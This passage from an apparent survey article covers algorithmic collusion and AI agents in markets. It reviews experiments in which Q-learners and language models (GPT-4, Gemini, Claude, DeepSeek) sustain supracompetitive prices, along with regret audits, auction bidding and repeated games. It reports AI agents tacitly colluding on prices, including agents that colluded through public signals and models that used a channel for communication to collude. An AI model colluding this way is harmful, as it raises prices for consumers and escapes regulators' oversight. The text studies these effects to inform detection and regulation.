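where s′ is the new situation and α is the weight on new evidence. Suppose the old estimate is 600, the round's profit is 34, and the best estimate in the new situation is 640. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new evidence is 34 + 608 = 642, and the estimate rises to 606.3. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, experimenting less as training goes on.

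Because the rival's last price is part of the situation, a Q-learner can learn to charge less after the rival has charged less, even though this rule does not explicitly include retaliation.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

After training, which typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, the Q-learners' profits averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

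High profits alone don't show that punishment keeps the prices up, so Calvano and colleagues ran a forced-deviation test. They made one trained seller cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn the most in that round, and then let both sellers follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next round, and the first seller also stayed low. Over the next few rounds both climbed back to roughly their old prices. Here is an invented path of this shape, with the first seller's profits in the market above:

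| Round | First seller's price | Rival's price | First seller's profit | Change from staying at 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forced cut) | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.17 | +7.42 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 27.25 | −6.50 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 30.42 | −3.33 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 32.66 | −1.09 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 33.70 | −0.05 |

With δ = 0.95, the cut costs the first seller about 2.7 overall, so this fairly mild punishment is enough to deter the cut. A tester has to add up profits over the whole path, because the cut can still be profitable even if the rival lowers its price in response. If both sellers had charged 1.80 in round 2 and then gone straight back to 1.92, the first seller would have lost only about 1 after gaining 7.42.

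The test also covers only the price cut that the experimenter chose. A smaller cut, or one repeated every few rounds, might go unpunished, and finding such a cut requires a best-response search.

### Collusion that depends on the training partner

Two Q-learners that train together may learn strategies that work only with each other. With 15 possible prices, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, there are 225 possible combinations of the two sellers' prices, and each learner ends up with a planned response to every one. Their strategies need to be compatible only in the few combinations they reach. Another pair may settle on different prices and return to them through a different sequence, so a seller moved from one pair to the other may respond to its new partner's normal price as if it were undercutting.

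In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn paired sellers from separate training runs. Collusion consistently broke down, and the sellers moved to competitive prices. When the researchers restricted the strategies that the sellers could learn, leaving them less room to fit a particular partner, collusion persisted with new partners.

A forced-deviation test with the original partner would not have revealed this weakness. The result is partly reassuring for regulators because competing firms would not normally train their pricing software together. But firms that buy the same software, or agree on how to design it, could end up with compatible strategies. Cross-play without further learning is also weak evidence about sellers that keep learning after they meet, which could learn to collude with their new rivals given enough time.

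### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high when no seller punishes undercutting, because a learner may have stopped experimenting too soon. Suppose a seller tries a price of 1.66 early in training, while its rival is still charging random low prices, and earns little. After the rival settles at 1.92, a price of 1.66 would earn 41.17. But by then the seller rarely experiments, so it may never correct its low estimate of what 1.66 earns.

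*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites several studies that trace apparently collusive prices to too little experimentation or to the structure of the learning rule. It also cites Asker and colleagues, who found that prices depend on whether an algorithm learns from the profits it would have earned at prices it did not charge. A best-response test can expose these learning failures because the agent could still profit by cutting its price.

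More surprisingly, prices can be high even when no seller fails to learn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, considers a seller that uses a no-regret learner and a rival that then chooses its own pricing strategy with that learner in mind. Prices end up well above the competitive level, even though the rival's prices need not respond to anything the learner does and so cannot contain a threat.

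An invented example shows how. One customer arrives each round, will pay up to 10, and buys from the cheaper seller. Prices are whole numbers, costs are zero, and ties are split. Seller B draws its price at random every round: 10 with probability 0.4, 6 with probability 0.3 and 4 with probability 0.3. Seller A is a no-regret learner and finds out what each price earns on average:

| A's price | Chance of a sale | A's average profit |
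|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 9 | 40% | 3.6 |

A settles on 9 because no other price does better. B then makes the sale whenever it draws a 6 or a 4, and earns 3.0 per round on average. The customer pays an average of 6.6, although ordinary competition would have pushed the price down to about 1. B charges low prices often enough that A stops trying to undercut them. If B charged 8 every time, A would learn to charge 7, and B would earn nothing.

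Agent A is playing its best reply, and agent B earns more than it could with any fixed price once A has adjusted. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two strategies can be in equilibrium with each other and keep prices near the monopoly level even though neither contains explicit threats, so a regulator who looked only for retaliation would not find any.

### Auditing prices for regret

Regulators usually cannot rerun a market with one price changed. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, from 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang therefore propose an audit of the data that a seller's own algorithm collects. The audit computes the seller's calibrated regret, which is its swap regret averaged over rounds:

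Calibrated regret = (1/T) Σₚ max over p′ of Σ_{t: pₜ = p} ( u(p′, oₜ) − u(p, oₜ) ),

where pₜ is the seller's price in round t, p′ is an alternative price, oₜ stands for the rivals' prices and other conditions, and u is the seller's profit. A seller passes if the figure is close to zero.

The audit treats the rivals' prices as fixed, which lets it detect sellers that hold a price by threatening each other. Two sellers that hold 1.92 this way would pass a best-response test, but both fail the audit. Each has a regret of 7.42 per round, because a price of 1.66 would have earned more against the prices its rival actually charged. In the example without threats, A passes, but B fails by a wide margin because it earned only 3, when a price of 8 in every round would have earned 8 against A's price of 9. If every seller passes, their prices are close to a correlated equilibrium of the single-round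 game, and in the two-seller market above the only such equilibrium is the competitive price.

Failing the audit does not prove collusion, because a seller with bad software can have high regret while harming only itself. Passing does not rule out collusion either, because the auditor may not know the seller's costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, a 2025 sequel, points out that sellers can pass by pretending to have higher costs than they do. In the two-seller market, charging the monopoly price of 1.92 when the rival does the same maximizes profit for a seller whose unit cost is 1.53. If the true cost is 1 but the auditor accepts 1.53 as plausible, the auditor will find no regret at that price.

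The auditor also needs to know what other prices would have earned. The original audit gets this from sellers that randomise their prices and record the probabilities. The sequel relaxes the requirement that every price have some chance of being used, but the auditor still has little to estimate from if a seller charges the same price every day.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learners need very long training, which makes them an unlikely choice for a real shop, but language models need none. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. Each copy was shown up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. Neither copy was told the demand formula, and the two could communicate only through prices.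 The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had the market to itself. Without this check, high prices might simply reflect incompetence.

Fish and colleagues instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit. They tested two versions of the instructions, which differed by a few lines, and ran each version 21 times. Version P1 repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. Version P2 encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices under P1 were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the maximum. Under P2, the average price was 1.69 and profits corresponded to a Δ of about 0.55. Models given P1 also answered, 20 times out of 20, that a lower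 price usually sells more, so the extra information in P2 does not explain the difference.

When the P1 experiment was repeated with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the profits corresponded to a Δ of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 still charged well above the competitive price, but captured less of the possible gain than GPT-4 had with the same instructions.

The language of the instructions can matter as well as the wording. Neves and Bussmann (2026) also found prices above the competitive level in a two-seller market run by language models, and the outcomes differed between English and Portuguese instructions.

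### Do these models fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's notes need not reflect what drives its choices, so the researchers also tested whether changing the notes changed prices. They reset the market to an early round, replaced one model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and recorded its next price. Across 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the notes may itself have affected prices, but it cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions. Both effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92.

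It is less clear that a price war would have followed. Fish and colleagues also estimated how a seller's price depended on the prices in the previous round. Under P1, a seller cut its price by about 1 cent after its rival cut by 10 cents, and roughly half of that reduction carried over from each round to the next. They describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But starting from the monopoly price, a one-round cut of 10 cents raises the cutter's profit by about 4.3, while the estimated response costs it only about 1.0. The models might react more strongly to a larger cut, since the estimate averages over ordinary price changes. A test that forces one seller to make large cuts would settle this.

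Sellers may therefore keep prices high partly because they expect, without good reason, that undercutting would reduce their profits. If so, a seller more willing to undercut should earn more. When Fish and colleagues paired a P1 seller with a P2 seller, the P2 seller charged less and earned more. The P1 seller responded by charging less than it would against another P1 seller, but both prices stayed above the competitive level.

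Lee's experiment supports this reading. Four sellers competed in the same kind of market for 200 rounds, run by small, cheap models from four companies with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. In the first 30 rounds, sellers run by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cut their prices after about half of all new undercuts. After that, they did so after only about one in five, even though prices were still high. When two Gemini sellers shared a market with two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged an average of 6 cents less, and the Gemini sellers let them. DeepSeek's profits corresponded to a Δ of 0.87 and Gemini's to 0.59.

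### Prices that no threat could support

Lee ran 20 markets for each mix of models. In the table, a market counts as settled if prices changed in at most 5 of its last 50 rounds. The GPT model is GPT-5 nano. The competitive price for four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Average Δ | Average price | Settled markets (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
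| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low Δ can result from prices that are too high as well as from competition. The all-GPT markets had the lowest profits and the highest prices, because prices in 14 of the 20 markets drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most customers buy nothing. The GPT sellers' plans contained only rules for staying close to the other sellers' prices, with no profit calculation. Lee reports prices alongside profits because a regulator who saw only the profits might mistake these markets for competitive ones.

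Four of the all-Gemini markets stayed at a price of 3.00, which was not an equilibrium, although the models described it as a stable cooperative one. With 100 customers, each seller earned about 3.4 per round, but a seller that cut its price to 1.79 would have earned about 54. Each would have earned 8.2 at the competitive price, so the threat of a price war could not make 3.00 worth keeping. A best-response test would distinguish these markets from those in which sellers gain from high prices.

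Opening prices seem to have mattered a great deal. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every market and Claude at 2.50, and both largely stopped adjusting after about 30 rounds. The instructions allowed prices between 0 and 5, and Claude's opening price is the midpoint of that range. A different ceiling might have changed both the opening prices and the prices at which the markets settled. Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model, but every model received the same instructions, and Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by rewording a few lines. The result is better read as a property of a model together with its instructions.

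### Whether variety breaks collusion

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, as they usually would in practice. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in the two-seller market. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

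| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models (δ = 0) | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees rival prices, one that does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| One model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One model, one Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 1.51 | 2% |
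| One large model, one of 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |

The first four rows fit the direction the theory predicts, since collusion needs patience and a rival that can detect price cuts. But the theory also predicts that one short-sighted seller should end collusion altogether, and prices stayed 10% above the competitive level. Much of that 10% may not be collusion. In one typical run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted seller charged 1.60. The short-sighted seller's best reply to 1.65 is already about 1.55, because it can charge more when its rival is expensive.

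The Q-learner results resemble cross-play, because the two kinds of seller had not learned to deal with each other. A thousand rounds is a short time for a Q-learner, so the experiment does not rule out collusion after many more rounds. The difference in model size increased the time to agreement from about 195 rounds to 458 but hardly changed the price. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

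Lee's results do not support a general rule that mixing models lowers prices. The average Δ was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the uniform ones, a difference chance could easily explain. Adding Gemini sellers tended to raise Δ above the average of the corresponding uniform markets, while markets with one of each model fell well below it. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the seven mixtures differed significantly from its uniform counterparts in Lee's main test, so the pattern across mixtures is stronger evidence than any single mixture. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies language models that choose quantities instead of prices, and Lee reports that pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

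These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' goals, information and learning methods, while Lee gave every model the same goal and information. Using models from different companies may therefore give a market little protection if they all pursue long-run profit and monitor each other's prices.

The number of sellers is a harder disagreement. Keppo and colleagues report that collusion weakened with four sellers and failed to emerge with five, where prices were only 3% above competitive. But they measured every market against the two-seller price of 1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. With the market's other parameters unchanged, the comparison looks like this:

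| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. With five sellers, the lowest price in the final round still averaged about 15% above the competitive level. Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers kept prices close to or above the monopoly level in most four-seller markets. Extra sellers seem to make collusion harder for some models, but they don't reliably prevent it.

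Telling agents to care less about the future also had different effects across studies. Keppo and colleagues eliminated collusion by setting the discount factor δ to 0 in the instructions. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 only that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.69, the same as without that instruction, and the models' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Both results can hold because an explicit zero is a far stronger instruction. But a firm that adds a vague sentence about discounting should not expect lower prices.

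Evidence is mixed on whether telling models not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI*, a ban written into the instructions did not reduce collusion, but an external system of enforcement did. The two experiments used different models and kinds of market, and neither result will necessarily hold for a new model or market.

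Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) extends the concern to larger groups of agents. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese-language summary by 冷眸 (2026), the agents in Anthropic's paper colluded on prices through public signals without communicating directly, and agents built on the same underlying model tended to make the same decisions. Fish and colleagues deliberately prevented their agents from exchanging messages, which many real sellers could do. They cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that could communicate used the opportunity to collude.

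## Language models in auctions where honesty is optimal

Sellers that keep prices high may be responding sensibly to their rivals. A bidder acting alone in a single second-price auction has no such reason to misreport its value, because its bid determines only whether it wins, not the price it pays. A language model that misreports there either has made a mistake or is pursuing a goal outside that auction.

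### Five models in seven kinds of auction

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2026) examines whether language models could stand in for people in auction experiments. It covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small open model Llama-3-8B, and GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering. In each auction, three copies of one model competed. Each copy was given the rules, its own value and an instruction to maximise expected profit, then wrote a short plan followed by a bid.

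They measured how far the bids strayed from theory:

deviation = 100 × (average of |b − b\*|) / (average of b\*),

where b is the bid and b\* is the theoretical bid. In a second-price auction, b\* is the bidder's value. In a first-price auction with three bidders and evenly spread values, it is two-thirds of the value.

Published experiments with people rarely include the individual bids, so Shah and colleagues simulated a human population for each auction. They chose the shares of people who bid at, above and below the theoretical level to match the published summaries. The human figures are therefore approximate. A dash marks fewer than 30 usable bids.

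| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, values partly shared | 9.3 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 53.1 |
| Ascending, exits visible | 3.5 | – | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Ascending, exits hidden | 5.8 | – | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – |

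GPT-5-mini was almost perfectly honest where honesty was optimal. In the ascending auctions, it stated the right strategy but never went through the price steps, so there were no bids to measure. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made sizeable errors, but like people, they did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and better when the price rose in steps. In eight of the ten possible pairs of auctions in the table, GPT-4o did worse in the same auction as people did.

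In the second-price auction, about 92% of people's misreports were overbids, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's were underbids (ignoring bids within 2% of the value). About two-thirds of Claude's misreports were overbids.

The other two auctions sold an item worth the same to everyone, but each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of its worth. The winner is often the bidder with the most inflated estimate, and a bidder who ignores this overpays. GPT-5-mini deviated by 30% in the first-price version and 15% in the second-price version, so its near-perfect bidding did not carry over to this harder problem.

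### Fifteen rounds of feedback

In the main experiment, each auction was independent of the others. To see whether repetition helps, Shah and colleagues also had GPT-4o play 15 rounds in a row, with new values each round. Before each bid, they showed the model its own past values, bids and profits, along with everyone's past bids, and told it to learn from them.

Bidding did not improve over the 15 rounds. In first-price auctions, the mean deviation from the theoretical bid was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five (25% of the average theoretical bid). In second-price auctions, it rose from 0.1282 to 0.1447. Neither change was statistically significant, and neither auction type showed a significant trend across rounds.

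Second-price auctions give a bidder little feedback on this kind of mistake. Suppose a bidder with value v bids d less than that, against two honest rivals with values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 49. The cut matters only if the higher rival bid lands between v − d and v. On average it costs

(v·d² − ⅔·d³) / 49²

per auction. With a value of 30 and a bid of 27, the bidder loses an auction it should have won 7% of the time, or about once in 15 rounds. The average cost is 0.10, compared with an honest gain of 3.75.

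Copies of the same model also reduce the harm from one another's errors. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o underbid by an average of 12% of the mean value. If all three bidders cut their bids by 12%, the one with the highest value still wins but pays less. Their combined gain rises from 12.25 to 15.19 per auction, at the seller's expense. Each bidder would gain even more by switching to honest bids while the others keep underbidding, but this is hard to tell from its past profits.

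The experiment tested one model that learned only from text in its prompt, so it provides little evidence about agents whose training continues over thousands of auctions. GPT-4o's deviation in second-price auctions also varied between experiments, from 8.7% in the main one to 12.8% in the first five rounds of this one, so a small improvement could easily go undetected in 15 rounds.

### When the best strategy is obvious

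Shengwu Li introduced obvious strategy-proofness in 2017 to explain why people bid more honestly in some strategy-proof auctions than in others. Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for every participant. A strategy is obviously dominant if, wherever an alternative first departs from it, the worst outcome of keeping to the strategy is at least as good as the best outcome of the alternative.

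The ascending auction meets this definition. The price rises until only one bidder remains, who pays the price at which the last rival left. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the price is 6. The bidder gains nothing by leaving now and cannot lose by staying with a plan to leave at 10. Once the price reaches 10, the bidder still gains nothing by leaving and cannot do better by staying.

A sealed-bid second-price auction is strategy-proof but fails the test. The worst outcome of an honest bid of 10 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best outcome of a bid of 8 is to win for free and gain 10. An honest bid would also have won for free against the same rival bids, but to see that 8 is never better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

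Li also shows that in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can make every member better off by departing from honesty. This result covers a single run without side payments, so it does not rule out two bidders taking turns to win over many rounds.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) casts doubt on whether obviousness fully explains why people do better with a rising price. In one experiment, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising clock determine the outcome. Their decision was the same as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, so obvious strategy-proofness predicts no improvement. Yet the clock closed about half of the gap in misreporting between the sealed-bid auction and an ascending auction with visible exits. The paper proposes that a rising price draws attention to a local comparison, which bidders find easier to make.

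Shah and colleagues tried something similar with language models. They kept the sealed-bid auction but told each bidder to think of its bid as the price at which it would automatically drop out as a clock price rose. Deviation fell from 11.8% to 6.2% for GPT-4o and from 26.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Claude's fell only from 8.1% to 7.1%, and the share of its bids within 2% of the value dropped from 28% to 7%. Gemini's deviation rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues explain the Gemini result by saying the model was already close to honest, but that would explain why it didn't improve, not why its deviation nearly doubled.

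### Changing the interface and the wording

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) studied such changes more systematically, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Three bidders had independent values between 0 and 49 dollars. In sealed-bid second-price auctions, all four models underbid on average. An ascending auction in which bidders could not see when others dropped out reduced the average underbid from 5.3 to 0.3 dollars for Gemma, from 3.3 to 0.5 for GPT-4o, from 1.6 to 1.2 for Gemini and from 0.5 to 0.1 for Claude.

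They then kept the sealed bid and changed only the text. One addition explained why honesty is safe: "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." Another, the payoff tree, set out what happens if the bidder wins and if it loses, and made the same point about payment. These are some of the results, averaged over the four models:

| Change to the text | Average error before, in dollars | Average error after |
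|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| All bidders are rational, and all of them know it | 3.16 | 2.13 |
| Consider the worst case for each possible bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Consider what the other bidders will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Adopt a risk-averse attitude | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The payoff tree and the safety explanation each reduced errors in all four models. Zhu and colleagues had chosen both as main comparisons. Each effect was significant when tested on its own (p = 0.017 and 0.015), but both narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold after correction for all twenty changes the team tried. The evidence that these explanations help is good but not conclusive.

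More reasoning did not reliably improve the bids. A prompt to think about rivals, which is unnecessary in a strategy-proof auction, made the models shade their bids further. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43% but barely changed the bids. The safety explanation improved the bids, although none of the 600 plans repeated its point. A tester who judged the models by their stated reasoning would therefore have picked the wrong intervention.

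### Honest rankings in matching

Zhu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on deferred acceptance, a method for assigning students to schools. Each student submits a ranking of schools and first applies to their top choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until no school rejects anyone. The method is strategy-proof for the students.

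With four students and four single-place schools, the models put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. The error fell to 0.2% when the models were told that a rejection only redirects an application and never eliminates it. It rose to 7.8% when they were asked to think one rejection ahead, and to 9.1% when they were asked what others expected them to do.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an obviously strategy-proof version, in which students say, one at a time, whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors in this version, Gemma answered 1.4% of the questions wrongly, and Claude 8.2%. These rates are not comparable with the errors in full rankings, which are counted in misplaced pairs of schools rather than wrong answers.

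Knowing that a rule is strategy-proof is not enough to predict how honest models will be. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank five options under several matching mechanisms. Under deferred acceptance, the models reported honestly substantially more often than people in a comparable experiment, 45–55% of whom did so. But top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism in which applicants trade their priorities, did not always produce more honesty than a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof.

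Misreporting also shows in the outcomes. If everyone is honest, top trading cycles always gives an efficient result, one where no reassignment could help one applicant without hurting another. In some markets that Hoshino and colleagues described as job searches, fewer than half of the results were efficient, so in most of those runs at least one applicant must have misreported.

### Telling a mistake from an exploit

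A tester can check whether a misreport is profitable by rerunning the auction with the honest report, keeping the rivals' bids fixed, and comparing the two payoffs. In a single second-price auction, a misreport never earns more than the honest report. GPT-4o's underbids therefore lowered its own expected profit, and it would be wrong to call them manipulation.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) count a misreport as a violation only if it changes the outcome in the agent's favour. No agent's misreport can do this under correctly programmed second-price rules, so any violation would point to a fault in the auction. In their sealed-bid experiment, one model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. Another did so in only one trial, though its other bids were close to its value. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most.

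In repeated auctions, the comparison has to cover every round and account for how rivals and the seller react. Even then, a bidder may profit from misreporting by accident. In the earlier two-round auction, where the seller set the second reserve at 80% of the first bid, an honest bidder with a value of 10 earned 10 in total. A bidder that always offers 88% of its value would earn 10.96 without understanding the reserve.

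A second check is to change the incentive and see whether the bids follow. If a model lowers its first bid when that bid sets the next reserve, and stops doing so when the reserve is fixed, it is responding to the opportunity. Combining the two checks gives four cases:

| Does the misreport pay? | Does it change with the incentive? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Habit or misunderstanding |
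| No | Yes | A failed attempt to exploit the rules, or a goal the payoff leaves out |
| Yes | No | A mistake that happens to pay |
| Yes | Yes | Exploitation |

The evidence suggests that GPT-4o bids below its value out of habit. Zhu and colleagues found that 66% of its plans for first-price auctions included an intention to do so, as did 68% for second-price auctions and 60% for third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. Its bids averaged between 82% and 88% of its value in all three. Bidding below value is right in a first-price auction, but the equilibrium bid in a third-price auction is above the bidder's value.

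Checking one agent's payoff would still miss collusion, such as bidders taking turns to win. To detect collusion, the tester has to add up the partners' gains and check whether the behaviour continues when the partners change.

### Disguised and altered auctions

A model that bids exactly its value may have worked out from the rules that this is optimal, or it may have recognised a textbook auction and recalled the answer. The difference matters because real markets often use rules that no textbook describes.

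Zhu and colleagues also tested newer models. Under the usual wording, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 0.03 dollars. The researchers then described the same auction by calling the highest rival bid the bidder's "price to win" and saying that a bidder who exceeds it wins and pays that price. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to 8.7 dollars and Gemini's to 2.2, while the two GPT models still bid honestly.

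In many of its plans, Claude mistook the auction for a first-price one, correctly derived the best bid for that format, and concluded that it should bid two-thirds of its value. With a value of 30 and two honest rivals, that mistake costs 0.97 per auction, about a quarter of what honest bidding would earn. The new description left out the phrase "second-highest bid", and Claude had probably relied on such wording to identify the auction.

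Evidence from other games is mixed on how common this is. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models played worse as positions became less familiar, and that without extended reasoning they played no better than random in the least familiar positions. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised simple games such as tic-tac-toe and found little change in performance, even under heavier disguises that the models rarely identified in their reasoning. Like tic-tac-toe, a second-price auction is simple enough to solve from its rules, but Claude Sonnet 5's errors show that a capable model may not do so.

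Familiarity with an auction format can also make a model look strategic. In a simulated eBay-style auction, Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed closing time, but in only 2 of 30 when a late bid extended the auction. The model may have been responding sensibly to the closing rule, or it may have been repeating what it had read about last-minute bidding on eBay, which is well known.

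A disguised auction keeps the incentives and replaces the familiar language, for example by presenting the bids as requests for machine time. An altered auction keeps the familiar language and changes the incentives. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid minus 5. Winning is now worthwhile whenever the highest rival bid is less than the bidder's value plus 5, so the best bid is the value plus 5, whatever the rivals do. The two tests separate three kinds of bidder:

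| Auction | Recalls "bid your value" | Always shades | Works from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard second-price | Value | Below value | Value |
| Disguised second-price | Unpredictable | Below value | Value |
| Second-highest bid minus 5 | Value | Below value | Value plus 5 |

A discount works better than a surcharge. If the winner paid 5 more than the second-highest bid, the best bid would be 5 below the value, and a model that always bids below its value might come close to it by luck. Varying the discount between auctions would also stop a model from passing with one memorised answer. Before each test, the experimenter should ask the model what the winner would pay for a given set of bids. If the model answers wrongly, it has misread the rules, and its bids cannot show whether it would have found the best strategy had it understood them.

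## Language models in repeated games, with and without announcements

Agents that meet repeatedly can reward or punish one another for earlier moves, and can make and break promises. Language models are convenient for experiments on this behavior because the experimenter can change the rules, the agents' memory or the length of the game by editing a prompt, though each of these choices can also change the result.

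### Putting a repeated game into a prompt

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, an early example, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) described a game's payoffs in text and asked two models to choose an option. After each round, they added both models' choices and scores to the prompts and asked again, for ten rounds in total. They gave the options the neutral names F and J so that a word like "cooperate" would not sway the models. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 144 kinds of two-player game. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination.

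One of these games was the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other loses 5. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected once and then cooperated in every later round, and GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Changing the order or names of the options made no difference. But when GPT-4 was told in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3.

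Whether GPT-4's harshness was a failure depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If both know that round 10 is the last, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both should defect then. Nothing done in round 9 can then affect round 10, so both should defect in round 9 too, and so on back to the start. If there might always be another round, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile, as it can for pricing agents. With these payoffs, if a single defection would end cooperation for good, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the chance of another round is at least 0.4.

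The games in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Akata and colleagues treat the length of their ten-round games as known, so GPT-4's constant defection was consistent with equilibrium.

The form of the history also matters. A prompt that repeats every past round gets longer each round, so the total text the model processes grows with the square of the number of rounds. A summary is shorter but can hide patterns. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (2025) varies whether the history contains the agent's own past actions or everyone's, and whether it contains past payoffs or past regret.

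### Measuring a language model's learning regret

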